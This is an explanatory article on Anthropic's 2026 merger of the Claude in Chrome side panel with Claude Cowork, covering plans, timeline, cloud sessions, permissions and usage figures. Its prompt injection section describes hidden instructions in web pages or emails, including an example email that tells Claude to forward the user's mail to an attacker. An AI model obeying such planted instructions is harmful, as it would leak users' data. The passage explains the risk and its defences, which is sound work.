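# Claude Cowork in the Chrome browser

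## What Anthropic announced and what the products are

On 12 August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, combined two of its products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages and act on them. Users talk to Claude in a side panel that stays open beside the web page. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's assistant for office work that takes many steps. From 12 August, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the side panel ran as a Cowork session.

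Max and Team subscribers could use the new panel immediately, and Anthropic promised it to Pro subscribers over the coming weeks. The Pro rollout may have taken longer. Anthropic's help page *Get started with Claude in Chrome* still described it as under way in mid-November, though the page may have been out of date. On Enterprise plans, the extension was off until an administrator turned it on.

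Before this change, users could not continue a conversation from Chrome's side panel in the other Claude apps. Claude could already work across several tabs, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) date to September 2025. Now someone preparing a budget could ask Claude in Chrome for amounts and dates from several suppliers' websites, let it open the sites, read the invoices and build the spreadsheet, and then open the same session in the desktop app to add files from the computer or compare the result with last month's budget. The conversation also appeared in the user's Claude history. Skills and connectors (both explained below) that the user had already set up worked in the panel with no further configuration, as 9to5Mac's *Claude’s Chrome side panel is now a full Cowork session* reported.

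### Anthropic's extension, Google's browser

Google's role is limited to making Chrome and running the Chrome Web Store, where users find the extension. Users have to install Claude in Chrome separately, grant it permissions and sign in with a Claude account. Engadget's *Claude Cowork can now run in a Chrome sidebar* distinguishes the two companies, describing an "Anthropic browser extension" inside a "Google-owned browser". Anthropic's product page, *Claude in Chrome*, calls the product "a Google extension", which could mislead a quick reader. The next sentence on the page is about the Chrome Web Store's rules on user data, not who makes the software.

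One of the extension's permissions lets it read the text of web pages. Another, which Chrome labels "debugger", lets it click buttons, type and take screenshots. Others let it open, close and switch tabs, and put the tabs Claude is using into a coloured group so the user can distinguish them from their own tabs. As of mid-November 2026, the extension ran only in Chrome on a computer. It did not support phones or other browsers built on Chromium, the open-source code Chrome is based on.

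Anthropic introduced the extension in August 2025 as Claude for Chrome, and its name has changed once since. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) used the original name, and Engadget was still using it a year later.

### Agents, Cowork and sessions

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking or editing files, rather than only answering. The model receives the user's request and issues a tool call, a message that names an action such as opening an email. Software performs the action and returns a tool result, here the email's content. The model reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating this process until it finishes or needs the user.

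Cowork is an agent in this sense. According to Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat*, users steer a chat turn by turn, but give Cowork a goal and come back to a finished result. The product grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says that developers had quickly begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides code, and that the company built Cowork as a simpler version for everyone else. Anthropic advertises Cowork for office work, such as going through a folder of regional accounts and flagging the variances, or checking incoming contracts against a company's own playbook and writing a memo on each.

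A Cowork session is one saved task or conversation, together with its context. Cowork first ran on the user's own computer. In July 2026 Anthropic began to offer sessions that run on its servers and belong to the user's account, so that a person could start one at a desk and check it from a phone. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* announced these cloud sessions, and the August change to the side panel builds on them. As of late November, Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* listed local files among the things a cloud session can reach only while the desktop app is open and connected.

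In Cowork, a connector is a direct link between Claude and another service that doesn't go through the browser. For example, the Microsoft 365 connector has let Claude send email and manage calendar events since July 2026, provided an administrator allows it, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). A skill is a saved set of instructions for doing a task in a repeatable way, such as laying out a weekly report in a company's usual format. Plugins, which also work in the new panel, bundle skills and connectors into a single installation.

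Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced in September 2026 that Cowork and chat were merging on the Pro and Max plans, so that a user could hand over a large task from any conversation without choosing a mode first. Enterprise customers got the same arrangement in October (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). By early December, Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, described Cowork as "now part of Claude" but added that some accounts were still waiting for the merged version. A Cowork session, as the August announcement called it, may therefore appear on a user's screen as a conversation with Claude.

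### The plans

The extension comes with Claude's paid plans but not its free one. Pro, the cheapest paid plan for individuals, cost $20 a month or $200 a year in early December 2026. Max cost $100 a month and Ultra $200. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported on 30 October that Max 5x was being renamed Max and Max 20x was being renamed Ultra, at unchanged prices. "Max" in the August announcement therefore covers both of the current Max and Ultra plans.

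The Team plan is for groups of 2 to 150 people. Anthropic charges $25 a month for a standard seat, or $20 with annual billing. A premium seat has higher limits and costs $125 a month, or $100 with annual billing. The Enterprise plan is for organisations that want tighter central control over access and records. The higher individual tiers mainly provide more usage, which matters for agents because a multi-step task uses up a plan's allowance faster than a chat does.

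### Why an agent needs a browser

Anthropic says on its Cowork product page that Claude is meant to use a connector where one exists, the browser when no connector will do, and direct control of the computer's screen as a last resort. The company says connectors come first because a direct link is faster and more precise than navigating a screen.

But someone has to build a connector, and the service has to offer an API, an interface through which other programs can exchange data with it. Much workplace software has neither. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples. A vendor portal is a website where a supplier's customers log in to check orders or fetch invoices. A company with forty suppliers may have to use forty portals, each with its own layout, and few suppliers have much reason to write software for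 one customer's AI assistant. Nearly all such tools do have a web page designed for people, so an agent that can read text and press buttons can use them as they are.

Anthropic has arranged integrations with many services, and Engadget also saw the August update as valuable because the extension covers tools that lack one. The extension is also useful for services Claude can already link to directly. Anthropic's own examples include sorting files in Google Drive and logging sales calls in Salesforce, and Claude has direct links to both. Using the browser for these tasks is convenient because the page is already open, the user has already signed in, and Claude can work on exactly what the user is looking at.

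Claude in Chrome can use websites where the user is already logged in. When a person signs in to a website, the site usually stores a small file, called a cookie, in the browser, and the browser sends it back with every later request as proof of identity. Claude works inside that same browser, so the requests it makes include the user's cookies. The user does not need to give Claude a password, and the site generally treats Claude's actions as the user's own. Two weeks after the side panel changed, Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* introduced an alternative for people who do not want this, a separate browser inside the desktop app that starts without the user's tabs or logins.

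### Prompt injection

The main danger of such an agent is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system acts against its user's wishes. Attackers can hide the instructions in a web page, email, document or form field, and the text may be invisible to a person looking at the same screen. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to draft replies to some emails, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other emails to the attacker. If the attack works, Claude treats that instruction as part of its task.

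The attack is possible because a language model receives both the user's request and the page's content as text, and nothing in that text reliably distinguishes the user's instructions from those a stranger has planted. When Anthropic announced the pilot in August 2025, it compared the problem to phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. In November 2025, the company called every web page an agent visits a potential route for attack.

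The harm from a planted instruction depends on what the agent can do. A chatbot with no tools that follows one gives a bad answer. An agent that browses without any logins can be led to the wrong public page or pass on whatever the user has told it. In the email case, the user's login gives the attacker both access to the mailbox and the ability to send messages. The same applies to a customer database or an online shop. Anthropic therefore advises people to keep Claude in Chrome away from sensitive sites and to consider using a separate browser profile (a second set of logins and settings within Chrome) that has no access to sensitive accounts.

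Anthropic's August announcement described the new panel's risks as those of any agent that acts in a browser. This description is fair but incomplete, because a side-panel session can now also use connectors the user has set up elsewhere. A successful attack from a web page could therefore, in principle, reach services the user does not have open. Anthropic uses several defences, including an automatic check that compares Claude's actions with the original request. In the company's own tests in August 2026, almost no attacks got past the full set, but it acknowledges that these measures cannot remove the risk.

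### Timeline, August 2025 to December 2026

The dates are those that Anthropic gives in its release notes and announcements, except for the change of plan names, which EconoTimes reported.

- **26 August 2025:** The extension starts as a pilot with 1,000 Max subscribers.
- **16 September 2025:** The pilot grows to 10,000 Max subscribers.
- **24 November 2025:** The extension enters beta for all Max subscribers.
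- **18 December 2025:** The beta opens to every paid plan.
- **12 January 2026:** Cowork appears as a research preview for Max subscribers on Mac computers.
- **9 April 2026:** Cowork becomes generally available on macOS and Windows.
- **7 July 2026:** Cowork starts to reach the web and mobile apps.
- **12 August 2026:** The Chrome side panel becomes a Cowork session.
- **26 August 2026:** Claude in Chrome becomes generally available, and Cowork gets a built-in browser.
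- **16 September 2026:** Cowork and chat begin to merge on Pro and Max plans.
- **23 October 2026:** The merged version becomes generally available on Enterprise plans.
- **30 October 2026:** Max 5x and Max 20x become Max and Ultra.
- **5 November 2026:** Enterprise plans get new security and administrative controls.
- **Early December 2026:** The merged version is still reaching some accounts.

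## Two separate products, August 2025 to July 2026

The Claude in Chrome extension is four and a half months older than Cowork. It originally worked with web pages, while Cowork worked with files on the user's computer. Anthropic released and expanded the two products separately until the summer of 2026.

### The extension grows from 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic started the pilot on 26 August 2025. Its staff had already used early versions of the extension to schedule meetings, draft email replies and handle routine expense reports, according to the company's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Anthropic thought browser agents were inevitable because so much work happens in browsers. However, it did not consider this extension ready for general use, as Claude had still followed some planted instructions in security tests. It therefore limited the pilot to 1,000 Max subscribers and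 asked for people whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

Anthropic also wanted evidence from real use, arguing that internal tests could not reproduce the range of requests people make, the websites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. It planned to use what it learned to improve the model and its classifiers, which automatically detect suspicious instructions. Pilot users could grant or withdraw Claude's access to each website, and Claude asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of site altogether, including financial services.

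The September updates made longer tasks practical. From 16 September, when the pilot grew to 10,000 people, Claude kept working after the user switched to another tab, as long as Chrome stayed open. Users could also save a prompt as a shortcut and run it again. On 29 September Anthropic admitted the remaining Max subscribers on its waiting list and let Claude read and act on all the tabs a user dragged into a group reserved for it. Claude also gained built-in knowledge of how to navigate Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Slack and GitHub, so a user could ask it to schedule a meeting without explaining where to click. In October, Claude Haiku 4.5, a faster model, became the default, and Claude became able to upload images to websites.

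On 24 November every Max subscriber got access, along with two features that reduced the need to watch Claude work. Scheduled tasks ran a browser job at set times. With plan approval, Claude wrote a plan and, once the user approved it, carried out the whole workflow within the approved limits without asking again. The user therefore gave approval before Claude had read most of the pages involved.

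Anthropic opened the beta to all paid plans on 18 December. Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users* (2025) highlighted the new recorded workflows. The user pressed a record button, performed a repetitive task and saved the recording, and Claude learned to repeat the steps. Anthropic also linked the extension to Claude Code, so programmers could have Claude build a web page, test it in Chrome and read the browser's error messages. People could also start a task in the Claude desktop app and have Claude do the browser part in Chrome. Cowork adopted this arrangement a few weeks later.

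Anthropic's general release notes list no further update to the extension between then and July 2026. However, they omit the August change to the side panel, so they may omit other changes too. The extension stayed in beta throughout.

### Cowork starts on a single computer

Anthropic released Cowork in the Claude app for Mac on 12 January 2026. It was a research preview, an early release so Anthropic could learn what people would use it for. Only Max subscribers could try it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*).

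The user chose a folder, and Claude could read, edit and create files in it. Anthropic's examples included sorting and renaming the files in a downloads folder and turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Claude made a plan, worked through it and kept the user informed. It could also split a large job among sub-agents, which worked in parallel, each with a fresh context. *Cowork, a research preview* gives the example of someone choosing between four suppliers, who could have a sub-agent research each one and then ask for a comparison.

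All this happened on the user's own computer. Cowork used a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs inside the real one. This is meant to stop a mistake or an attack in the code Claude runs from affecting the rest of the computer.

Accounts differ on how much of Cowork ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's January release notes and *Inside Claude Cowork*, an analysis by the security company Pluto Security, say that all of it did. Anthropic's more detailed *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, in its October 2026 version, says that only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and code written by Claude run there. It says the agent loop, the cycle in which the model chooses an action and receives its result, runs directly on the computer and reads and changes the user's files. If so, the virtual machine does little to protect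 the connected folders, and their safety depends on the app's permission system. Anthropic may have changed the design after January, or it may have simplified its first description.

A session stayed on the computer where it started and did not sync to the web or mobile apps. The user could not switch between Cowork and an ordinary chat partway through. A session could end early if the user closed the app or the computer went to sleep. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* still included this warning in November 2026 for tasks left over from this period.

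Cowork also kept its history on each user's computer. As of March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, this included both conversations and project data. Syracuse University had switched Cowork off for all its users, mainly because it could not monitor what they did with it. The university's *Claude Cowork — Overview and Security Considerations* (2026) also noted that this history could stay on a laptop indefinitely, or be lost if someone wiped the machine and reinstalled its software.

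Access widened quickly. Pro subscribers got Cowork on 16 January, Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January, and Windows users on 10 February. Plugins arrived on 30 January, starting with 11 that Anthropic's staff had built and used. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) described, among others, a sales plugin that researches prospects and automates follow-ups, and a legal plugin that reviews documents and flags compliance risks. Cowork at first saved plugins on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*. On 24 February, Anthropic added a marketplace through which companies could distribute plugins. Scheduled tasks, which required the computer to be awake, came a day later.

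On 17 March Pro and Max subscribers began to get Dispatch, a feature for directing Cowork from a phone. The work still happened on the desktop. According to Pluto Security, a message went from the phone through Anthropic's servers to a component on the user's computer, which started a session there and reported back. From 23 March Claude could also open files, and point and click on the computer's screen, which made Dispatch more useful to someone away from their desk.

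The preview ended on 9 April. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced general availability on Mac and Windows for all paid plans, along with new controls for companies.

### How the two worked together, and what stayed apart

Cowork could use the extension from its first day. If a task involved a website, Claude could open it in Chrome, fill in forms and extract data from sites that had no API, then put the results into a file. According to Anthropic's product page for the extension, Claude in Chrome gathers the information and Cowork turns it into Excel models, comparisons and reports, without the user having to copy and paste.

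To set this up, the user had to install the extension and turn on a Claude in Chrome connector in the desktop app's settings. In early September 2026, Anthropic's instructions still described the connector as off by default, so the user had to enable it for each conversation.

A Cowork task could use Chrome, but a conversation that began in the side panel could not become a Cowork task. In the supplier invoice example, someone who started in Cowork could have Claude collect the amounts from the suppliers' websites and save a spreadsheet in a folder. Someone who started in the side panel, perhaps because an invoice was already on the screen, could have Claude read the same pages, but to continue in Cowork they had to open the desktop app, start a new task and explain the job again. The amounts Claude had found and any corrections the user had made did not carry over.

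By spring the two products also had overlapping features. The extension got scheduled tasks in November, and Cowork got them in February. The extension had saved prompts and recorded workflows, while Cowork had skills and plugins for much the same purpose. Until the August update, a person who had taught Claude a weekly routine in Cowork presumably had to set it up again in the panel.

### What people used Cowork for

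Anthropic published figures on Cowork's use on 7 July 2026, the day it announced the web and mobile versions. The announcement put the share of use that was not software development at more than 90%, without giving a sample or a method. Both are in a companion post, Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026). The company sampled 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May, drawn from more than 600,000 organisations. An automated system sorted them into 20 categories of work, and no human analyst read individual sessions. The largest categories were these:

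| Category | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |

The top two categories, business operations and content creation, make up half of all sessions. Business operations covers jobs such as combining scattered updates into one report, reconciling spreadsheets and building checklists for new employees. Content creation covers drafts, slide decks and proposals. Anthropic calls all this "the work around the work", meaning tasks that belong to many jobs but are rarely anyone's main responsibility.

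The "more than 90%" figure holds only if software development excludes DevOps, the work of deploying software and keeping it running, which has its own row in the table. Software development alone makes up 8.7% of sessions, leaving 91.3% for other uses. Adding DevOps brings the technical share to 15.7% and leaves about 84%, so most use was still something other than programming.

The categories also inflate the largest share, business operations. Anthropic had no categories for marketing, finance or human resources, and it acknowledged that such work mostly counts as business operations. It collected a fixed maximum number of sessions per hour, so busy hours are underrepresented and the figures cannot show total Cowork use. About 5% of the sessions were personal. The sample averaged at most two sessions per organisation, so it is very broad but reveals little about how any one company works.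 The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reported several of these caveats along with the headline numbers.

The result is not surprising. Anthropic had always offered Cowork for general office work, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork AI agent is now available on mobile and web* remarked, and programmers already had Claude Code. The figures are better evidence of how customers divided their work between Cowork and Claude Code than of how people use AI agents in general. In April, Anthropic had written that the vast majority of Cowork use came from outside engineering teams, but it gave no numbers. That statement was about users' departments, whereas the May study classified their tasks.

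Anthropic did not report how many of the sessions involved a browser, so the study cannot show how often people used Cowork with the extension.

### Sessions move to Anthropic's servers

Anthropic used these findings to explain why it was bringing Cowork to phones and the web. It wrote that office work of this kind accumulates overnight and between meetings, while Cowork stopped when the user left the laptop. Two weeks earlier, TestingCatalog's *Anthropic prepares Cowork support for mobile apps* (2026) had described a hidden Cowork entry in a version of Claude's iPhone app. The rollout began on 7 July with Max subscribers. People who could not install the desktop app, for example on a locked-down work computer, could now use Cowork for the first time.

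Claude's language model had always run on remote servers, and in July the rest of the session moved there too. When a user starts a cloud task, Anthropic's servers create a sandbox, a temporary environment closed off from other customers' sessions. The agent loop and any code Claude writes run in this sandbox. Internet traffic has to pass through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. A separate part of Anthropic's systems calls the connectors, so the long-term credentials for a user's email or calendar never enter the sandbox. When the session ends, the servers destroy the sandbox. These details come from the October version of the architecture overview, and Anthropic may have refined some of them since July.

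The conversation and the finished files go to the user's Claude account, and the user can open them on any of their devices. After the session, Anthropic does not keep working files that Claude made but did not give to the user, and it advises users to save anything they want to have later.

Claude now keeps working after the user shuts their laptop, and if it needs a decision, it sends the question to the user's phone. Scheduled tasks run even if all the user's devices are off. In Anthropic's example, a user schedules a 6 am task to prepare for Monday's client meeting. Claude goes through the email threads, call transcripts and recent news, writes a briefing, and drafts a follow-up email without sending it.

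Cowork still needs the desktop app to be open and connected to use anything on the user's own computer. Thurrott's *Claude Cowork is Now Available on Mobile and Web for Max Subscribers* listed local files, local connectors, browser use and control of the computer's screen as features that need the app. A cloud session that needs a local file sends a request to the desktop app over a connection that Anthropic manages. Cowork checks the request against the user's permissions and the list of connected folders, and a copy of that one file then goes to the server. If the app is closed, the session keeps running without access to the computer. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, by 20 November a cloud session could use local files only if the user had started it on the desktop or it was a scheduled task.

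The change is a drawback for people who chose Cowork because it worked on their own machine. Anthropic's servers now process the local files a session opens, and the company also holds the conversation history. Deleting a session also deletes the copies of local files, subject to Anthropic's retention rules.

In July 2026, cloud sessions were the default, but desktop users could switch back to local processing, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork lands on web and mobile* (2026). TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* also described local sessions as still supported. The local option ended for Pro, Max and Ultra users on 6 October 2026. Tasks already running on a computer could finish there, but new ones ran in the cloud, and Anthropic directed users who wanted to work locally to Claude Code.

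In late November, another of the company's help pages still had instructions for switching between cloud and local sessions. These may be meant for Team and Enterprise customers, since their existing desktop installations kept the local option. The instructions were out of date for most individual subscribers.

### Why the account came before the panel

Chrome's side panel and the Claude desktop app are separate programs. Before July, the desktop app ran the Cowork session, and the history was stored on the same computer. A browser extension cannot start a virtual machine on its own, so a Cowork session in the panel would have had to rely on the desktop app. Anthropic could perhaps have built this, since the app could already control Chrome through the extension. But the panel would have lost its session whenever the user closed the app, and the user still could not have seen the conversation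 on their phone.

Running the session on a server removes both problems. The panel then needs only an internet connection and a signed-in user, as the web and mobile apps do, and the extension already required a Claude account. Anthropic's August announcement also says that users can change devices because sessions belong to the account.

The rules for Enterprise customers are further evidence that the panel depends on cloud sessions. On Enterprise plans, the panel runs as a Cowork session only if an administrator has turned on Cowork in the cloud. Otherwise, users get the earlier version, the classic side panel.

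For the five weeks between the July and August releases, cloud sessions were still awkward to use with a browser. A user could ask Claude from a phone to fetch an invoice from a supplier's portal. For Claude to use that person's login, the request had to go from Anthropic's servers to the desktop app on a computer that was still running, and then to the Chrome extension. If the user had discussed the invoice with Claude in the side panel that morning, that conversation was not available on the phone.

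## What changed in the side panel in August 2026

Since the update of 12 August 2026, the side panel has looked the same as Cowork on the web and desktop. The update brought most of Cowork's features to the browser but removed two features from the classic panel.

### The classic panel and the Cowork panel compared

| | Classic side panel | Cowork side panel |
|---|---|---|
| History | Separate from the other Claude apps | Part of the user's Claude history |
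| Other devices | Conversation stays in the panel | Conversation continues in the desktop, web and mobile apps |
| Skills, plugins and connectors | Not shared with Cowork | Same as in Cowork |
| Approval | In manual mode, the user approves a plan in advance | Automatic by default, or action by action in manual mode |
| Recorded workflows | Yes | No |

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome* described the extension as "pure Claude", without projects, connectors or memory between sessions. Claude could use what it had read earlier in the same task, but nothing from previous tasks. A user can now reopen last week's session and continue it. Finding the session may take some scrolling, because in late November people could search their cloud sessions only by title.

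On 25 August, Anthropic extended memory to Cowork in the cloud. Memory is the set of facts about a user that Claude keeps from one conversation to the next. The panel's sessions run in the cloud, so they should have it too, although the release note mentions only chat and Cowork.

Skills saved in the side panel now work in the desktop app, and vice versa. For example, someone can teach Claude in the panel to lay out a table of supplier costs, save that as a skill and run it later from the desktop app. Connectors let Claude continue a browser task outside the browser. It could read an invoice on a supplier's website and email the amount to a colleague through the Microsoft 365 connector, without opening the mailbox in a tab.

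The new panel starts in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude works without stopping at every step while a separate check reviews its actions. Users can choose a different mode, and the panel saves their choice. The default may use up a plan's allowance faster than other modes. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* warned that the extra checking used more of the limit, but the warning was gone by 12 November, either because Anthropic had changed how it counts this usage or because it had shortened the page. Browser work in any mode counts towards the same limits as the rest of Claude and takes more computing than an ordinary chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting*.

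One of the two lost features is the plan. The November version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains that in the classic panel's manual mode, Claude first lists the websites it wants to use and describes how it will do the task. The user can approve the plan or ask for changes. After approval, Claude works on those websites on its own, but it must ask before using any others or taking sensitive actions such as downloading a file.

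In the Cowork panel, Claude may ask a question or two before it begins. In manual mode, it asks for approval for each action, and the user can allow that action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. For a company with forty suppliers, the classic plan would have listed the supplier portals Claude intended to visit before it opened any of them. In the new panel, Claude asks about each site when it gets there. This interrupts the user more often but lets them look at the page before deciding.

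The other lost feature is the recorded workflow, and its nearest substitute in the Cowork panel is a skill. Recording is easier for someone who knows which buttons to press but would find it tedious to write the steps down.

Anyone who misses either feature can open the three-dot menu in the panel's upper right corner and choose "Switch back to classic". Anthropic's help pages give no end date for the classic panel.

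### How Claude sees and controls a page

Claude sees a page through screenshots, which show the layout, the buttons and anything that exists only as an image. The extension also reads the page's text, which gives Claude the exact characters of details it might misread in a screenshot, such as an invoice number.

After each action, Claude looks at the page again to see what happened, so a task with many clicks involves many exchanges between the browser and Anthropic's servers. This is probably one reason Anthropic warned in its November 2025 guide that the extension could be slower than doing the work by hand.

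According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens the panel, and whatever they show becomes part of the conversation. Opening the panel beside a payroll page therefore shares everything visible on that page, even if the user only wants to ask about something else.

Accidentally sharing a page has more lasting effects than in the classic panel, because the conversation is now saved in the user's history and can be reopened on their other devices. Anthropic can also keep a copy of the latest screenshot in its record of the automatic safety check. It advises people not to open the panel on pages showing information they do not want stored with the session.

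On individual plans, a privacy setting determines whether Anthropic may use conversations to improve its models. In late 2025, Anthropic included data collected through the Chrome extension under this setting but excluded raw content from connectors unless someone copied it into the conversation. Different rules could therefore apply to the same invoice depending on whether Claude read it on a supplier's website or fetched it through a connector. Anthropic says it does not train Claude on Cowork conversations from Team and Enterprise customers.

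Claude's tab group shows which tabs Claude is using, but it is not a security barrier, because Chrome grants the extension's main permissions for the whole browser.

In mid-November Anthropic listed 15 permissions that the extension needs. Some are minor, such as playing a notification sound or learning the size of the screen so that clicks land in the right place. Four matter most for what Claude can do:

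- **Debugger** gives the extension access to the tools that programmers use to inspect and control web pages. This is the most powerful of the four, because with it Claude can do most of what a person could do on the page.
- **Scripting** allows more than reading a page's text. With it, an extension can run its own code inside a page, and such code can also change what the page contains.
- **Tabs** lets the extension see the addresses and titles of open tabs, as well as manage them.
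- **Native messaging** lets the extension exchange messages with programs installed on the computer, from which Chrome otherwise keeps extensions separate. Anthropic's list describes the link to the Claude desktop app and Claude Code as something it will enable in future. Both integrations had been available since December 2025, so this entry is probably out of date.

### The invoice example, step by step

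In the supplier invoice example from Anthropic's August announcement, the work moves between the user's browser and Anthropic's servers, then ends in the desktop app.

1. The user types the request in the side panel. It goes to the Cowork session on Anthropic's servers, where the model decides what to do first.
2. The model asks for a supplier's portal, and the extension opens it in a new tab. Chrome sends the supplier the user's cookies, as it would on any visit, and the portal shows the user's account. If the login has expired, the user has to sign in again. On a Mac, people who use the password manager 1Password can approve a request for it to fill in the login, and Claude never sees the password.
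3. The extension reads the invoice and takes screenshots. The text and images go to Anthropic's servers, where the model picks out the amount and the date. Anything else on the page, such as the supplier's bank details, goes with them. Claude then moves on to the next supplier.
4. Claude builds the spreadsheet from the figures it has collected. This takes place on Anthropic's servers, presumably in the session's sandbox, and the finished file goes to the user's account.
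5. The user opens the same session in the desktop app, which loads the conversation and the spreadsheet from the account. To compare the result with last month's budget, the app sends a copy of that file to the server.

Chrome has to stay open while Claude collects the figures, because the user's logins are there. If the user shuts the laptop before Claude finishes, Claude should be able to continue with the invoices it has already read, but it can't open any more portals. If last month's budget is in an online service with a connector, such as OneDrive, Claude can fetch it without the desktop app.

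Anthropic's help pages don't make clear whether the panel can do browser work without the desktop app. The August announcement lists local files and other programs as the things that need the desktop app, and Anthropic's product page for the extension says that nothing else needs to be open to use the panel. But Anthropic's 20 November help page on using Cowork on different devices says that Claude can read the current tab without the desktop app, while "driving a browser as part of a task" requires it. The extension's main help page says the desktop app is required only when Claude controls Chrome from another device or app. That version fits the announcement better, and the 20 November page probably describes the same rule less precisely.

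The last step is also uncertain. According to a note on the same 20 November page, a cloud session can use connected folders only if the user started it on the desktop or it is a scheduled task, which would exclude sessions started in the side panel. But one suggestion further down the page is to start a task in the panel and continue on the desktop "to work with the downloaded files". The restriction may apply only to people working from the web or a phone, since it appears in a note about those apps. A user who runs into it could try attaching the budget to the conversation instead of connecting its folder.

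The example also goes beyond Anthropic's safety advice. In late November, Anthropic still recommended starting with simple tasks, such as research or filling in a form, rather than complex, multi-step workflows. It also strongly advised against using the extension on work accounts that hold sensitive company data. A supplier's portal may well hold such data, depending on what the company buys and what the portal shows. Users who follow this advice strictly would have to leave out some of the portals in Anthropic's demonstration.

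In its November 2025 guide, Anthropic warned that Claude might stop partway through a long list. It suggested stating the total, for example by asking Claude to process all 47 emails, or having Claude confirm after every 20 items. Someone collecting invoices could tell Claude how many suppliers there are and compare that number with the rows in the spreadsheet. The warning concerns an older panel and older models, and Anthropic has not published a comparable list of weaknesses for the Cowork panel.

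### Which devices and plans have the new panel

The extension still runs only in Chrome on a computer, so people who use Microsoft Edge or Brave, which are also built on Chromium, need to install Chrome to use it. On a phone, users can follow a side-panel session in the Claude app, but Claude cannot act in the phone's browser.

It can use Chrome on the person's computer from there, but Anthropic's help pages are inconsistent about whether the desktop app must be open on that computer. Most say it must be. A page about the desktop app's built-in browser says that the session has to be connected to a desktop, but that with the Chrome extension the app doesn't have to be open. Keeping the app open meets both sets of requirements.

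Claude also needs the desktop app to control other programs on the computer. On 20 November, this feature was available on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and Anthropic was gradually releasing a beta version to Team and Enterprise customers.

The extension and the new panel reached subscribers at different times. On 26 August, Anthropic declared the extension generally available on every paid plan, but a Pro subscriber who installed it that month could still see the classic panel. Some help pages still called the side panel a beta after that date.

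On 5 September Anthropic described the Pro rollout as under way. In November its pages began to disagree:

- **12 November:** The permissions guide says that the side panel runs as a Cowork session, and makes an exception only for Enterprise plans.
- **15 November:** The main help page says the same near the top, but further down it still offers the panel to Pro subscribers "as the rollout reaches you".
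- **20 November:** The guide to Cowork on different devices lists the side panel under all paid plans.
- **29 November:** The safety page still promises the panel to Pro subscribers in the coming weeks.
- **5 December:** The troubleshooting page lists Pro among the plans on which the panel now runs as a Cowork session.

Most Pro subscribers, and probably all of them, had the new panel by early December. The main evidence against this is a sentence on the safety page that has barely changed since August. The sentence includes the Ultra plan, which got its name on 30 October, so someone edited it after that, but they may have only added the new name to a list. The page's security figures are also old, because they are based on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May. The troubleshooting page is more recent. It has advice for Enterprise users who can't see the new panel, which is to contact their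 administrator, but it doesn't suggest that Pro subscribers may have to wait.

If an employee on an Enterprise plan still sees the classic panel in December, an administrator may not have turned on the new one yet.

### Press coverage and evidence of use

News coverage of the August update was mostly favourable and relied on Anthropic's announcement. Engadget and 9to5Mac reported the update on the day of the announcement, without testing the new panel. 9to5Mac also compared it with the browser in Claude Code, which uses an isolated profile without the user's logins.

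The next day, TechRadar published *Claude Cowork is coming to your Chrome browser*, with a headline in which the writer said he might finally use the product. The article restates the announcement but gets the new safety check wrong. It reports that Claude will ask the user before any major action, such as submitting a form. Anthropic described an automatic check that compares the action with the original request, and the change was meant to make Claude ask the user less often.

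Belfiore (2026) was more critical in *Sur Chrome, Claude Cowork peut désormais lire et interagir avec vos onglets* ("On Chrome, Claude Cowork can now read and interact with your tabs"), published on the French technology site Clubic. He reminded readers that Clubic had reported two unpatched vulnerabilities in the extension a month earlier. His headline makes an old feature sound new, since Cowork had worked with Chrome from its first day.

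TechRadar's hands-on test, *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension*, covers the classic panel. The reviewer found Claude more useful than browser assistants that only summarise or rewrite the text on a page, but he was uneasy about having it act as his representative while he wasn't there. His experience is relevant to the new panel too, since both panels use the same logins, but it can't show whether saved sessions or shared skills make the new panel better.

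No one appears to have published an independent measurement of how often Claude completes tasks correctly in the Cowork panel. The evaluations Anthropic released with the general launch on 26 August measure resistance to attacks, not whether Claude copies the right amount from an invoice or finds every supplier. Until someone tests this, users have to check the results themselves, which reduces the time they save.

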